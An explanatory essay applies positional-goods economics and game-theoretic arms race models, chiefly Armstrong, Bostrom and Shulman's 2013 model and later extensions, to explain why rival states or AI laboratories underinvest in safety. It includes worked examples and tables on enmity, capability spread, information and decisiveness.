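# Military AI advantage as a positional good: arms race models and underinvestment in safety

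## What does it mean to call military AI advantage a positional good?

Arms race models of artificial intelligence (AI) describe mathematically how states or laboratories compete to build a powerful AI system before their rivals do. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman developed the best-known model in 2013, and other researchers have since produced many variants. In most of these models, a competitor can get ahead by putting less effort into making its system safe, so every competitor has a reason to do so. If they all do, the order of the race barely changes while the technology becomes more dangerous.

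That reasoning assumes that competitors want relative military strength, since strength protects a country only in comparison with that of whoever might attack it. Two hundred fighter aircraft are a lot if the neighbour has twenty, but not if it has a thousand. Economists call such things positional goods and have developed a body of theory about the waste they cause. Much of that theory concerns houses, suits and ice hockey, but it applies to weapons with little change. Applying it to AI involves one large complication, because an AI system may also bring benefits and dangers that don't depend on who is ahead.

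### Positional goods and positional externalities

The Cornell economist Robert Frank defines a good as positional if its utility depends on how it compares with others in the same category (*Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, 2004). Utility is a number representing how much a person, or in these models a state, values an outcome. A state that assigns 50 to one outcome and 40 to another prefers the first and will act to get it. Utility need not involve money or selfishness.

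Frank's example is the suit a candidate wears to a job interview. Looking good there means looking better than the other candidates, so when some of them wear more expensive suits, the rest make a weaker impression in the same clothes. Frank calls this a positional externality, a loss that one party causes others by improving its own relative position. If the others respond by buying better suits too, they have all spent money and each has the same chance of getting the job as before.

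Some goods are more positional than others. Frank's *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, which credits the economist Fred Hirsch with coining the terminology in 1976, illustrates this with two thought experiments. In the first, you choose between a 4,000-square-foot house while others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house while others have 2,000. In the second, you choose between four weeks of holiday while others have six and two weeks while others have one. Frank reports that most people choose the 3,000-square-foot house and the four weeks of holiday. Housing is therefore strongly positional and holiday time much less so, although people also care somewhat about absolute house size and relative holiday time.

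He then applies the distinction to two rival nations, each dividing its resources between weapons and domestic consumption. A country that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, but one that is weaker in arms may lose its independence. Each therefore shifts resources into weapons, and because the other does the same, the balance between them stays the same and both end up poorer without being more secure.

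In this account, an arms race arises because nations care more about their relative position in arms than in consumption. Frank points out that if they cared equally about relative position in both, there would be no arms race, because the attraction of having more weapons than the rival would exactly offset the penalty of consuming less. The difference shifts resources from what people value for its own sake to what they value by comparison, and this shift is what matters for safety.

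Military strength is "almost a completely relative concept", according to *Robert Frank (2008) on Positional Externalities* (2015), a blogger's outline of Frank's paper *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008). One exception is a country that needs only enough missiles to retaliate after an attack. It does not have to match its enemy one for one, and extra enemy weapons do little to weaken its ability to retaliate until they threaten the missiles themselves.

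States may also want superiority for prestige. The political scientist Lilach Gilady argues in *The Price of Prestige*, according to the University of Toronto, that governments pay for some costly weapons and space programmes much as people buy luxury goods, because the expense impresses others. One of her cases is a fighter aircraft whose low price drove buyers away. If she is right, some military demand is positional even where no rival poses a threat, and making an arms race more expensive will not reliably discourage it.

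### Why safety is what goes

The economist Thomas Schelling used ice hockey to explain why competitors give up safety. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a 1969 *Newsweek* report, published shortly after a hockey stick pierced the brain of Boston Bruins player Teddy Green. Players still did not want helmets, and many believed wearing one would slow them down and put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that going without was foolish, but said he did it because the others did and that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Another, Don Awrey, said after seeing Green that he would wear one whatever people said, but Schelling notes that anyone who watched the Bruins on television knew he did not.

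A column in the Taipei Times (2005) summarizes the argument from Schelling's 1978 book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. A hockey player who skates without a helmet may see and hear a little better, which raises his team's odds of winning, but he is also more likely to be injured. If he values the edge more than the protection, he takes the helmet off. Opponents do the same, so the advantages cancel and everyone is left with a higher risk of injury. According to the column, this is why players who never wear helmets by choice almost always vote for a helmet rule in a secret ballot.

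Competitive edge was one of several reasons hockey players went without helmets. *Newsweek* also quoted the Chicago star Bobby Hull, who attributed the bare heads to vanity, and other players feared ridicule. Schelling noticed that a rule reduces the ridicule too, since a player who chooses to wear a helmet can look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. The example is therefore more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring it.

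Game theorists call the bareheaded league a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by departing alone. Such an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. A player who puts on a helmet alone gives up his edge and changes nothing else, so the situation persists even though everyone in it would prefer another. Schelling calls this an "inefficient equilibrium". The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing (or skating bareheaded) is each side's best choice whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both held back.

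In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (2001), Frank and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same pattern in ordinary jobs, where dangerous work tends to pay more. In their account, a worker who gives up income for extra safety on his own can afford less and also falls behind others in living standards. When a regulation makes every worker buy the same safety, nobody falls behind. People should therefore value a safety rule for everyone more highly than the same protection bought alone. On this basis, they argued that the American government, which then valued a statistical life at about $4 million, should use a figure between $4.7 million and $7 million.

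The argument depends on income being largely positional and safety being largely non-positional. In *My Response to Robert Frank's Reply*, Friedman quotes Frank defending the claim about safety with another pair of imaginary worlds. In the first, your yearly risk of dying at work is 5 in 10,000 and everyone else's is 10 in 10,000. In the second, your risk is 2 in 10,000 and everyone else's is 1 in 10,000. Anyone who cares more about staying alive than about being safer than his colleagues picks the second world, where his risk is higher than theirs but less than half what it is in the first.

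The claim that relative position matters for income is disputed, because a worker can enjoy a pay rise that his neighbours also get. Kniesner and Viscusi (2002), replying to Frank and Sunstein, argue that relative economic position does not matter. The claim is stronger for military advantage, because it is hard to see how a country becomes more secure by acquiring a weapon on the same day as its enemy.

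Military AI differs from the hockey example in who gets hurt. A player without a helmet risks his own skull. Frank's 2004 lecture also discusses the growth in the size of American cars. The odds of dying in a collision rise roughly fivefold if the other vehicle is one of the very large ones, so people who buy heavy cars endanger other drivers. In the race models, an AI disaster is a failure that harms every competitor, whoever caused it. A state that cuts corners on safety therefore endangers itself, its rival and everyone else, including those who are careful. This adds an ordinary externality, like pollution, to the positional one.

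### The three parts of the prize

What a state stands to gain or lose from advanced AI therefore has three parts. The relative part is superiority over a rival, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The absolute part is economic and scientific benefit, such as new medicines or cheaper energy, which is worth having whether or not the rival has it too. The shared part is the disaster, which would harm both sides. The formal models differ considerably in detail, but their results depend on the ratio between these parts, and some invented numbers show why.

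Suppose AI brings each of two states 50 points of absolute benefit, whoever is ahead. The state that is ahead gains another 30 points and the other loses 30; if they are level, neither gains nor loses. A state that cuts safety effort pulls ahead of one that does not, but each state that cuts adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which leaves both with nothing. A state's expected payoff is its points if there is no disaster, multiplied by the probability of avoiding one. A state that cuts alone can expect 0.9 × (50 + 30) = 72, and its careful rival 0.9 × (50 − 30) = 18. If both cut, they are level, the chance of disaster is 20 per cent, and each expects 0.8 × 50 = 40.

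| | State B keeps its safety effort | State B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps its safety effort** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 18, B gets 72 |
| **State A cuts it** | A gets 72, B gets 18 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

A does better by cutting whether B is careful (72 against 50) or cuts (40 against 18). The same is true for B, so both cut and get 40, when both would have got 50 by being careful. Schelling's 1973 paper calls the effect of a choice on the chooser's own payoff its internality, and the effect on others its externality. Cutting raises the chooser's payoff by 22 and lowers the other side's by 32. When the two effects have opposite signs, whatever the other side does, and the externality is larger in size, the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

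If superiority is worth 5 points instead of 30 and nothing else changes, neither state cuts safety, even without a treaty. Against a careful rival, cutting yields 0.9 × 55 = 49.5 points, while staying careful yields 50. Against a rival that cuts, cutting yields 40 and staying careful yields 40.5. In general, if superiority is worth r, the absolute benefit is worth a, and each state's cuts add a probability p of disaster, a state does better by cutting when r/a is greater than p/(1 − p), which is one ninth in this example.

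A larger absolute benefit makes the states more careful, because a disaster would destroy it and they can get it without cutting corners. If superiority were all a state wanted, so that a were zero, no level of danger would deter it, since a draw would be worth no more to it than a catastrophe. That preference is absurd, which suggests that no real state treats AI as a purely positional good. Intermediate cases are harder to judge because they depend on what governments believe. A government convinced that the winner will also take the economic gains, for example, will treat those gains as relative rather than absolute. The figure of 30 also depends on other judgments, including how much a rival's safe victory would hurt, which the race models call enmity, and whether a lead in AI would be militarily decisive.

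Some contests of this sort are trust dilemmas rather than prisoner's dilemmas. Schelling described a person who prefers to carry a weapon if everyone else does and to go unarmed if nobody else does, and asked in a footnote whether nuclear weapons might be like that. A trust dilemma has two equilibria, one armed and one unarmed. The unarmed one lasts without enforcement once each side expects it, whereas restraint in a prisoner's dilemma has to be enforced. Schelling thought the visibility of weapons could change a situation from one type to the other, and that reliable inspections might help even where a ban was impossible.

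### Stockpiles and new technologies

Frank's two nations were accumulating kinds of weapons that already existed, and the waste in that kind of race is money. Each extra tank displaces a known amount of schooling or housing, and the rivals can stop buying tanks if they later recognize the waste.

Time is also scarce in a race to a technology that does not exist yet. The winner is whoever gets there first or with something better, and checking a system for dangerous faults takes weeks and skilled people that could go into finishing it. This choice between making a technology safer and making it arrive sooner or work better is called the safety-performance tradeoff. It applies only to precautions that delay a system or make it less powerful, and whose only benefit is preventing accidents. Making a weapon reliably do what its operators intend also makes it a better weapon, so no competitor has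 a reason to neglect that kind of safety work.

Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999), an earlier theory of such contests, treats arms competition as a matter of research and development, where older theory had mostly counted weapons. States in the model decide how much to spend on research based on where they stand relative to their rival, which captures the positional side of a technology race. But the model doesn't include danger from the invention itself. In the 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up.

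## Why would rational rivals give up safety to win a race?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI system. They use a few lines of algebra to work out how far competitors will reduce safety when all of them are rational and none wants a disaster. They note that the model also suits other technologies where being first brings a large advantage, and later researchers have applied it to companies and states.

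### The rules of the race

Each of n teams has a capability, c. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), which builds on the same model, describes capability as how quickly a firm could develop the technology with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. Teams don't choose their capability. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ, called the capability range.

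Each team chooses its safety level, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Its score is its capability, c, minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a less capable team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.4, which scores 0.4.

The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. In this example the winner has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while the team it beat would have had a 10 per cent chance. The loser's precautions make no difference, because its system never runs.

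A team that wins safely gets a utility of 1. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. Enmity runs from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the earlier example of two states, the 80 points for being ahead and the 20 for being behind become 1 and 0.25 on this scale, so the states' enmity is 0.75.

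### How far each team cuts

The easiest case to solve assumes that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This assumption has some basis. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that organisations knew their own resources and knowledge, but not how hard AI would be to build or which routes would lead to it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states building a military technology and treats this case as the least that states could know. The answers change when teams know their own capability or everyone's.

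Since the teams are all in the same position, we can expect them to choose the same safety level, so each wins with probability 1/n. We can find the level at which they stop cutting safety by supposing that one team lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε, while the others keep theirs the same.

The cut adds ε to the team's score, which changes the result only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. For small ε, the probability of this is just under ε/μ, however many rivals there are. Whoever wins, the AI works with probability s. If it works, the team gets 1 for its own victory and 1 − e for a rival's, so turning a loss into a win is worth s × e. The expected gain from the cut is therefore about ε × se/μ.

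Reducing safety hurts the team when it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. In that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster and gained nothing, so the expected loss is ε/n.

If the gain exceeds the cost, every team cuts further. If the cost exceeds the gain, every team restores some safety. They stop where the two are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

Safety can't exceed 1, so if μ is at least as large as en, the teams choose total safety and there is no disaster. Otherwise the probability of a disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

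*AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, expresses the same result in percentages, as a rule for any two-player race of this kind. A player should move resources from safety to speed only if the percentage fall in the chance that its AI is safe, divided by the percentage rise in its chance of winning, is smaller than the share of value it would lose if the rival won instead. In the 2013 model, the ratio is μ/(ns) and the share is e, which gives the same formula. The post derives the rule independently and describes the 2013 model as a special case.

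### Two teams, worked through

Consider a race between two teams with the highest enmity (n = 2, e = 1), where capability ranges from 0 to 1.5. If both choose total safety, there is no risk, each wins half the time, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5.

Team A now lowers its safety to 0.9, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 56.4 per cent. A win is worth only 0.9 on average, but A's expected utility still rises from 0.5 to 0.508. B's falls from 0.5 to 0.436, a loss eight times as large as A's gain.

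B's best reply is to lower its own safety to about 0.84, and A's best reply to that is about 0.8. The cuts get smaller and smaller until safety settles at the level given by the formula, 1.5/(1 × 2) = 0.75. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet effect.

| | A's safety | B's safety | A's chance of winning | Chance of disaster | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both totally safe** | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
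| **A alone cuts a little** | 0.9 | 1 | 56.4% | 5.6% | 0.508 | 0.436 |
| **Both at equilibrium** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% | 25% | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| **A alone returns to total safety** | 1 | 0.75 | 34.7% | 16.3% | 0.347 | 0.490 |

At the equilibrium each team wins half the time, as it did when both were totally safe, so cutting safety has given neither an advantage. But the risk of disaster has risen from zero to 25 per cent, and each team's expected utility has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375. Neither team can recover this positional loss alone, because a team that goes back to total safety wins about a third of the time and has an expected utility of only 0.347.

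The game resembles a prisoner's dilemma rather than a trust dilemma, although the teams choose from a sliding scale of safety levels instead of two options, and each team's best choice depends on what its rival does. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that the two-state version has only one equilibrium in which both sides behave alike. When μ is less than en, that equilibrium is not total safety for both, so a rival's assurance that it will be careful only makes a small cut in safety more attractive.

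The teams still keep three quarters of their safety. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes precautions as reducing a team's performance, and *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group guide to the book, points out that nobody would take them if that were their only effect. Racers keep some because a team with no precautions would gain nothing by winning. In the worked example, even against a rival with no precautions, a team's best reply is a safety level of 0.5. It would win less than a quarter of the time, but a lower level would ruin more victories than it added.

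### Why the capability range matters so much

In the worked example, the two teams' capabilities differ by 0.5 on average, so a safety cut of 0.1 rarely changes the winner. If μ were 0.1, the average gap would be about 0.03 and the same cut would nearly always decide the race. The equilibrium safety level would then be 0.05, with a 95 per cent chance of disaster. That chance is 50 per cent when μ is 1 and zero when μ is 2 or more.

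As μ approaches 0, safety disappears. The teams are then equally able, so whichever takes slightly fewer precautions is certain to win. Two shops selling the same product likewise undercut each other until neither makes a profit, because the cheaper shop gets all the customers. A team that refused to cut its precautions would lose, and its caution would protect nobody because only the winner's system runs.

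In this model, only the spread of capabilities matters. Capabilities ranging from 10 to 11.5 would give the same results as capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.5, so a highly capable field is no safer than a weak one with the same spread.

The model sets the score penalty for total safety at one point, so μ measures the spread of abilities relative to that penalty. Bova and colleagues interpret μ similarly, as the average difficulty of developing the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. If precautions carried a smaller penalty, μ would rise. In the worked example, cutting the penalty by a quarter would raise μ from 1.5 to 2, and both teams would choose total safety without any agreement.

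Armstrong and colleagues were less hopeful about changing μ, because they thought the technology largely determined it. They suggested directing research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage. Research that makes precautions less burdensome would work the same way, if that is possible.

### What the result depends on

In the abstract of the journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made their practical lessons conditional on the results persisting in "more realistic models and analysis". Several of their assumptions can be challenged, and relaxing them does not always make the race look safer.

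The model assumes a linear tradeoff, in which each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, from the first precaution to the last. Real precautions probably vary. Suppose instead that a safety level of s lowers the score by s², so that full safety still takes away one point, but the first precautions take away little and the last ones much more. In the worked example, the teams would then settle at a safety level of 0.61 instead of 0.75, because they would first drop the precautions that lower their score most. With μ at 0.1, they would keep 0.16 instead of 0.05, because dropping the precautions that lower their score least would gain them little. The shape of the tradeoff therefore affects how much danger the race creates, but the teams still cut safety in these cases.

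In comments published in *Superintelligence 28*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage questioned whether there is much of a tradeoff. He suggested that customers might reward careful companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people might need to be safe to be useful, so better firms might invest heavily in safety out of self-interest. A reader replied that the cases worth attention are those where incentives discourage safety, even if incentives elsewhere encourage it. That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but neither the reply nor the model shows how common those cases are.

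Research involves luck, so a weaker team sometimes gets there first, but simple race models assume that the team with the highest score always wins. The forum post on incentive gradients traces much of the pressure to cut safety in these models to this sharp line between winning and losing. If a tiny cut to safety turns certain defeat into certain victory, it is worth making almost regardless of the risk. The line is already blurred in the no-information case, because teams that don't know anyone's capability can't be certain that a cut will put them ahead.

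Emery-Xu and colleagues let the chance of winning rise smoothly with the lead, at a rate m that they call the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss, and when m is extremely high, the better performer always wins, as in the 2013 model. When m is 10, a lead of 0.1 gives a 73 per cent chance of victory. At that level, their formula for states that know nothing about capabilities gives a safety level of 0.83 in the worked example, so the risk of disaster is 17 per cent instead of 25. If m is below about 3.7, both sides choose total safety.

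The teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and cannot respond to what they see. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a dynamic process could replace this single choice. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) divides a race into many rounds, and in each round a team either follows precautions or ignores them and moves faster.

Repeating the race lets a careful team punish a reckless one by speeding up as well, which could deter recklessness, but it also allows less risky ways to get ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a repeated race and finds that always playing safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three levels of danger it examines. A rival can take one unsafe step, gain half a step's lead and play safe from then on, winning at almost no risk.

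*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds a more hopeful result for two firms that repeatedly choose whether to race. If risk grows steeply enough as capability outruns safety, it is an equilibrium for both firms to hold back. At intermediate levels of risk, it is also an equilibrium for both to race, so what each firm expects the other to do matters, as in a trust dilemma. Such expectations cannot help the teams in the single-choice model.

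**The model counts only the winner's safety**, which makes it more optimistic, since a project can cause harm during testing without finishing first. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, and find that both sides then take fewer of them. If the two sides count equally, the safety level in the worked example falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and the risk of disaster rises from 25 to 62.5 per cent. Each team has less reason to be careful because half the safety of its own victory now depends on its rival.

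Armstrong and colleagues assume that enmity is no greater than 1, which excludes teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. They also assume that a disaster harms every team equally, giving each a payoff of 0. Bova and colleagues note that a disaster need not end humanity to harm everyone equally, and suggest that an accident leading to a complete ban on the technology might do so for all firms. Equal harm is harder to assume for a military accident that devastates one country and leaves its rival mostly unharmed. A country that expects to be spared would have less reason to be careful.

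The model's payoffs cover only the teams, although most of the people a disaster would harm are not in the race. Leaving out these people omits much of the damage but does not change which outcome is best. The teams' combined payoff is already highest at total safety, because nobody in the model benefits from having AI sooner.

Leaving out outsiders' losses matters more when the racers themselves lose by waiting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that value arriving earlier for its own sake as well as winning. In an illustrative scenario, racing produces a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a rule that binds all three laboratories and serves their joint interest still accepts a 4.1 per cent chance. Gan says that this joint optimum leaves out losses beyond the laboratories' own stakes. A country with no laboratory in the race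 would get little of the prize but could suffer the full disaster, so it has reason to want an even slower pace than the laboratories would agree on.

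## Does knowing more about rivals make a race safer?

The race described so far assumes that teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues also solved it for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). In their model, more knowledge mostly increases the risk of disaster, although we might expect it to help by letting a team far ahead be careful and a team far behind give up. In the worked example, with two teams, the highest enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1.5, the risk is 25 per cent when teams know no capabilities, 50 per cent with private information and 52 per cent with public information.

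### Knowing only your own capability

With private information, each team fits its safety level to its own capability, x. At the equilibrium,

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

with total safety for any team whose capability is at least en − e + 1. In the worked example the denominator is 2, so a team's safety level is half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.3 keeps a safety level of 0.15, and one with 1.2 keeps 0.6.

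Weak teams cut safety more because a cut hurts a team only in the races it would have won anyway, and a weak team knows it would have won few of them. In a two-team race, a team with capability x beats its rival with probability x/μ, so a safety cut of ε lowers its expected payoff by about ε × x/μ.

The benefit of the cut depends on how many possible rivals it overtakes. Stronger teams give up more capability for safety, which brings everyone's scores closer together. In the worked example, each score is half the team's capability, so scores run from 0 to 0.75 instead of spanning 1.5 points. A small cut therefore overtakes twice as many possible rivals as it would if everyone chose the same safety level, and the gain is ε × 2se/μ. With e = 1, setting this gain equal to the loss from the cut gives s = x/2.

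This bunching also explains why confidence doesn't make strong teams careful. The strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75, the same level every team chose when none had any information. Because it is sure to win, it loses twice as much from cutting safety as a team with no information would, but it also gains twice as much. Every weaker team chooses less than 0.75. Even when enmity is lower, no team with private information is more careful than a team that knows nothing, so the race is never safer.

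### Knowing everyone's capability

With public information, the winner's safety depends on the gap between the two best teams, Δ. The leader wins with a safety level of Δ/e, or with total safety if Δ is at least e.

The leader keeps as much safety as it can without tempting the laggard to overtake it. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.4, the laggard could win by choosing slightly less than 0.1. That would give it nearly a 10 per cent chance of a safe victory, whereas it gets nothing if the leader wins. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.3, so that the laggard cannot pass it even by taking no precautions.

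If enmity is 0.5, the same lead lets the leader choose a safety level of 0.6. To win, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so victory would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the laggard has no reason to overtake.

Two teams in the worked example are 0.5 apart on average, and the leader can afford total safety in only one race in nine. That is why the risk comes to 52 per cent. The order of the two cases can change with enmity and with the capability range, as the formulas show for a few values:

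| Two teams | Nobody knows anything | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ = 1.5, e = 1** | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| **μ = 1.5, e = 0.5** | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| **μ = 4, e = 1** | 0% | 8% | 23% |

The last row shows where openness does the most harm. With private information, a race is dangerous only if both teams are weak, because even the winner must be weak. With public information, it is dangerous whenever the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. Once the capability range is wide, doubling it cuts the chance that both teams are weak to a quarter, but only halves the chance that they are close.

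For two teams, public information is more dangerous than private information when μ is above 1.67 at enmity 0.5, 1.44 at enmity 0.9, and 1 at enmity 1. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a general condition, μ > ((e + 1)³ + e²)/(3e), where e is enmity, but it doesn't match these figures. At enmity 0.9 it puts the threshold at 2.84. The 2013 model's formulas give (e + 1)² instead of (e + 1)³, and even the corrected condition holds only for enmity up to about 0.62. Above that, the risk under private information follows a different formula at the threshold, so we have to solve for the threshold separately.

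### Adding luck to the race

All these results assume that the team with the highest score is certain to win. When information is public, the leader therefore knows exactly how much safety it can maintain before the laggard passes it, and the laggard knows exactly how much safety it would have to cut to take the lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race between two states for a military technology, such as an advanced AI system or a biological weapon, in which luck makes the outcome uncertain. They treat each state's capability, which reflects things like national income and military spending, as fixed because they think such races are too short for a state to increase its budget much. The safety choice and the payoffs are the same as in the 2013 model, including a disaster that harms both states equally.

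The change is in how performance decides the winner. State i beats state j with probability

exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)),

where k is a state's capability minus its safety level and m is the decisiveness of the race. This is equivalent to adding a random amount of luck to each state's performance and giving victory to the higher total. The larger m is, the less luck there is. A state with a lead of 0.5 wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 1, 88 per cent when m is 4 and more than 99 per cent when m is 10.

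Nobody can measure m for AI, but there are ways to guess whether it is high or low. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the paper, compare the number of possible routes to the technology with how fast researchers can explore them. If nobody knows which algorithms will work, a weaker team may find the right one first, so m is low. If progress comes from running known algorithms on more computing power, the team with more computing power can expect to win, so m is high. On this view, random and sudden progress may be safer than steady progress, since states have less reason to take risks when they can't tell whether the risks will help them win.

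Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that risk rises with m when states know nothing or know only their own capability, except where the risk is zero. When information is public, they prove only that the risk is higher when m is unlimited than when it is near zero. In their simulations, the risk rises steeply, then falls slightly once m exceeds about 20.

Luck also affects whether public or private information is more dangerous. In the paper's main figure, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, public information is safer until m reaches 6, and more dangerous after that.

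| Decisiveness (μ = 1.44, e = 0.9) | Nobody knows anything | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **m = 4** | 0% | 36% | 31% |
| **m = 7** | 7% | 45% | 47% |
| **m = 20** | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| **No luck at all** | 20% | 49% | 49% |

The private and public risks for m = 4 and m = 7 come from the draft. The draft lists an enmity of 0.2 beside these risks, but they fit an enmity of 0.9, and at 0.2 even evenly matched states would choose total safety. The other entries come from solving the model's equations. In this example, openness is most harmful when a little luck remains. Without any luck, the private and public cases are equally dangerous, because 1.44 is almost exactly the threshold for an enmity of 0.9. With m at 20, the laggard still wins occasionally, having taken hardly any precautions.

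The no-information case is the safest in every row. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that it is always at least as safe as private information. The evidence that it is also at least as safe as public information is weaker, because it comes from the draft's simulations at a few extreme values of enmity and μ. Either way, the finding seems hard to use, because a government that has assessed its own laboratories can't forget what it learned.

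### Close rivals and distant ones

When information about rivals is public, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety sharply. Which effect is larger depends on m, mainly through its effect on close rivals.

Take two states that know they are equally capable. Each wins half the time, so a cut of ε costs ε/2. The same cut raises a state's chance of winning by about m × ε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost and the benefit are equal when

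s = 2/(me),

or at total safety if this is more than 1. At enmity 0.9, evenly matched states keep a safety level of 0.56 when m is 4 and 0.22 when m is 10. Their safety depends entirely on how well a small cut pays, so when luck increases they quickly restore it.

States with only private information react more slowly. A weak state doesn't know whether its rival is strong or equally weak, so it keeps cutting safety in case the race is close. More luck makes cutting safety less worthwhile, but it also lets weak and careless states win more often, which cancels part of the improvement. This is why the private case is more dangerous when m is low.

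Solving the public case for several gaps, with enmity at 1, shows how leaders and laggards behave:

| Gap in capability (e = 1) | Safety levels when m = 4 | Safety levels when m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.50 for both | 0.20 for both |
| **0.5** | leader 0.72, laggard 0.38 | leader 0.49, laggard 0.13 |
| **1** | leader 1, laggard 0.32 | leader 0.90, laggard 0.11 |

In this case, only the leader takes more precautions as the gap widens. The laggard takes fewer, because it rarely wins and gets nothing from the leader's victory, so it has little to lose by taking risks. The race still becomes safer, because the leader usually wins.

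A less hostile laggard takes more care when it falls behind. With enmity at 0.5 and m at 10, its safety level is 0.40 when the states are tied and 0.57 when it is half a point behind. If it won recklessly, it would lose the benefit it expects from a careful victory by the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that states which know they are far behind are often willing to develop technology safely, citing the countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their equations support this for moderate enmity but not for bitter enemies. They do make an exception for North Korea, whose enmity they consider high enough for it to race from behind.

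Other models of laggards reach similar conclusions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a new technology before learning how to reduce its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a 2021 version of that work found that a wider gap between leader and laggard increases the risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low. They also cite research on contests over time, in which laggards who don't know their rivals' progress try harder than those who know they are behind.

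Some evidence suggests that people take more risks when they know they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants chose between safe and unsafe steps over at least five rounds. Unsafe steps paid more and moved a participant forward faster, but increased the chance of a setback if that participant won or tied. Participants who were behind chose unsafe steps more often. The paper also cites earlier contest experiments in which people took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

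In this experiment, a setback harmed only the person who had taken the risks. In the race models, a laggard that takes risks endangers its rival's success as well as its own, so it has some reason to protect that success unless its enmity is at the maximum. The experiment is therefore closest to the case of maximum enmity, where the models also predict reckless laggards. It can't show how a moderately hostile state would behave.

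### When the loser's safety matters too

In the basic model, a reckless laggard does limited damage because only the winner's system runs. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races that proceed by a series of tests, any of which might go wrong. They weight the winner's safety level by γ and the loser's by 1 − γ, so a γ of 1 gives the basic model and a γ of 0.5 counts both equally. Lowering γ increases the risk regardless of what the states know about each other.

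One effect is that each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This halved the safety level in the worked example when nobody knew anything. The authors compare it to air pollution. States have reduced sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides since 1985, and the authors, citing the economist Todd Sandler, attribute the difference to how much of the benefit of a cut stays with the state that makes it.

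The other reason is that the loser is usually the weaker state, and weaker states tend to take fewer precautions. In the table above, a leader one point ahead when m is 10 has a safety level of 0.90, and the laggard has 0.11. If only the winner's safety counts, the laggard's recklessness matters only in the roughly one race in nine that it wins. If both count equally, combined safety is about 0.5 even before either state changes its choice.

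The value of γ for AI depends on whether the technology arrives suddenly or gradually. The draft suggests that γ would be close to 1 if one developer suddenly found a crucial algorithm and the others could copy a safe version. If progress were gradual, the losers would also have powerful systems by the end of the race, and the safety of those systems would matter nearly as much as the safety of the winner's. Making the leader careful would then address only about half of the danger.

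### A decisive race and a decisive prize

Discussions of military AI use "decisive" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In this model, it describes how reliably a small lead wins the race, regardless of how much the winner gets. The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" refers to the prize, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals militarily and politically.

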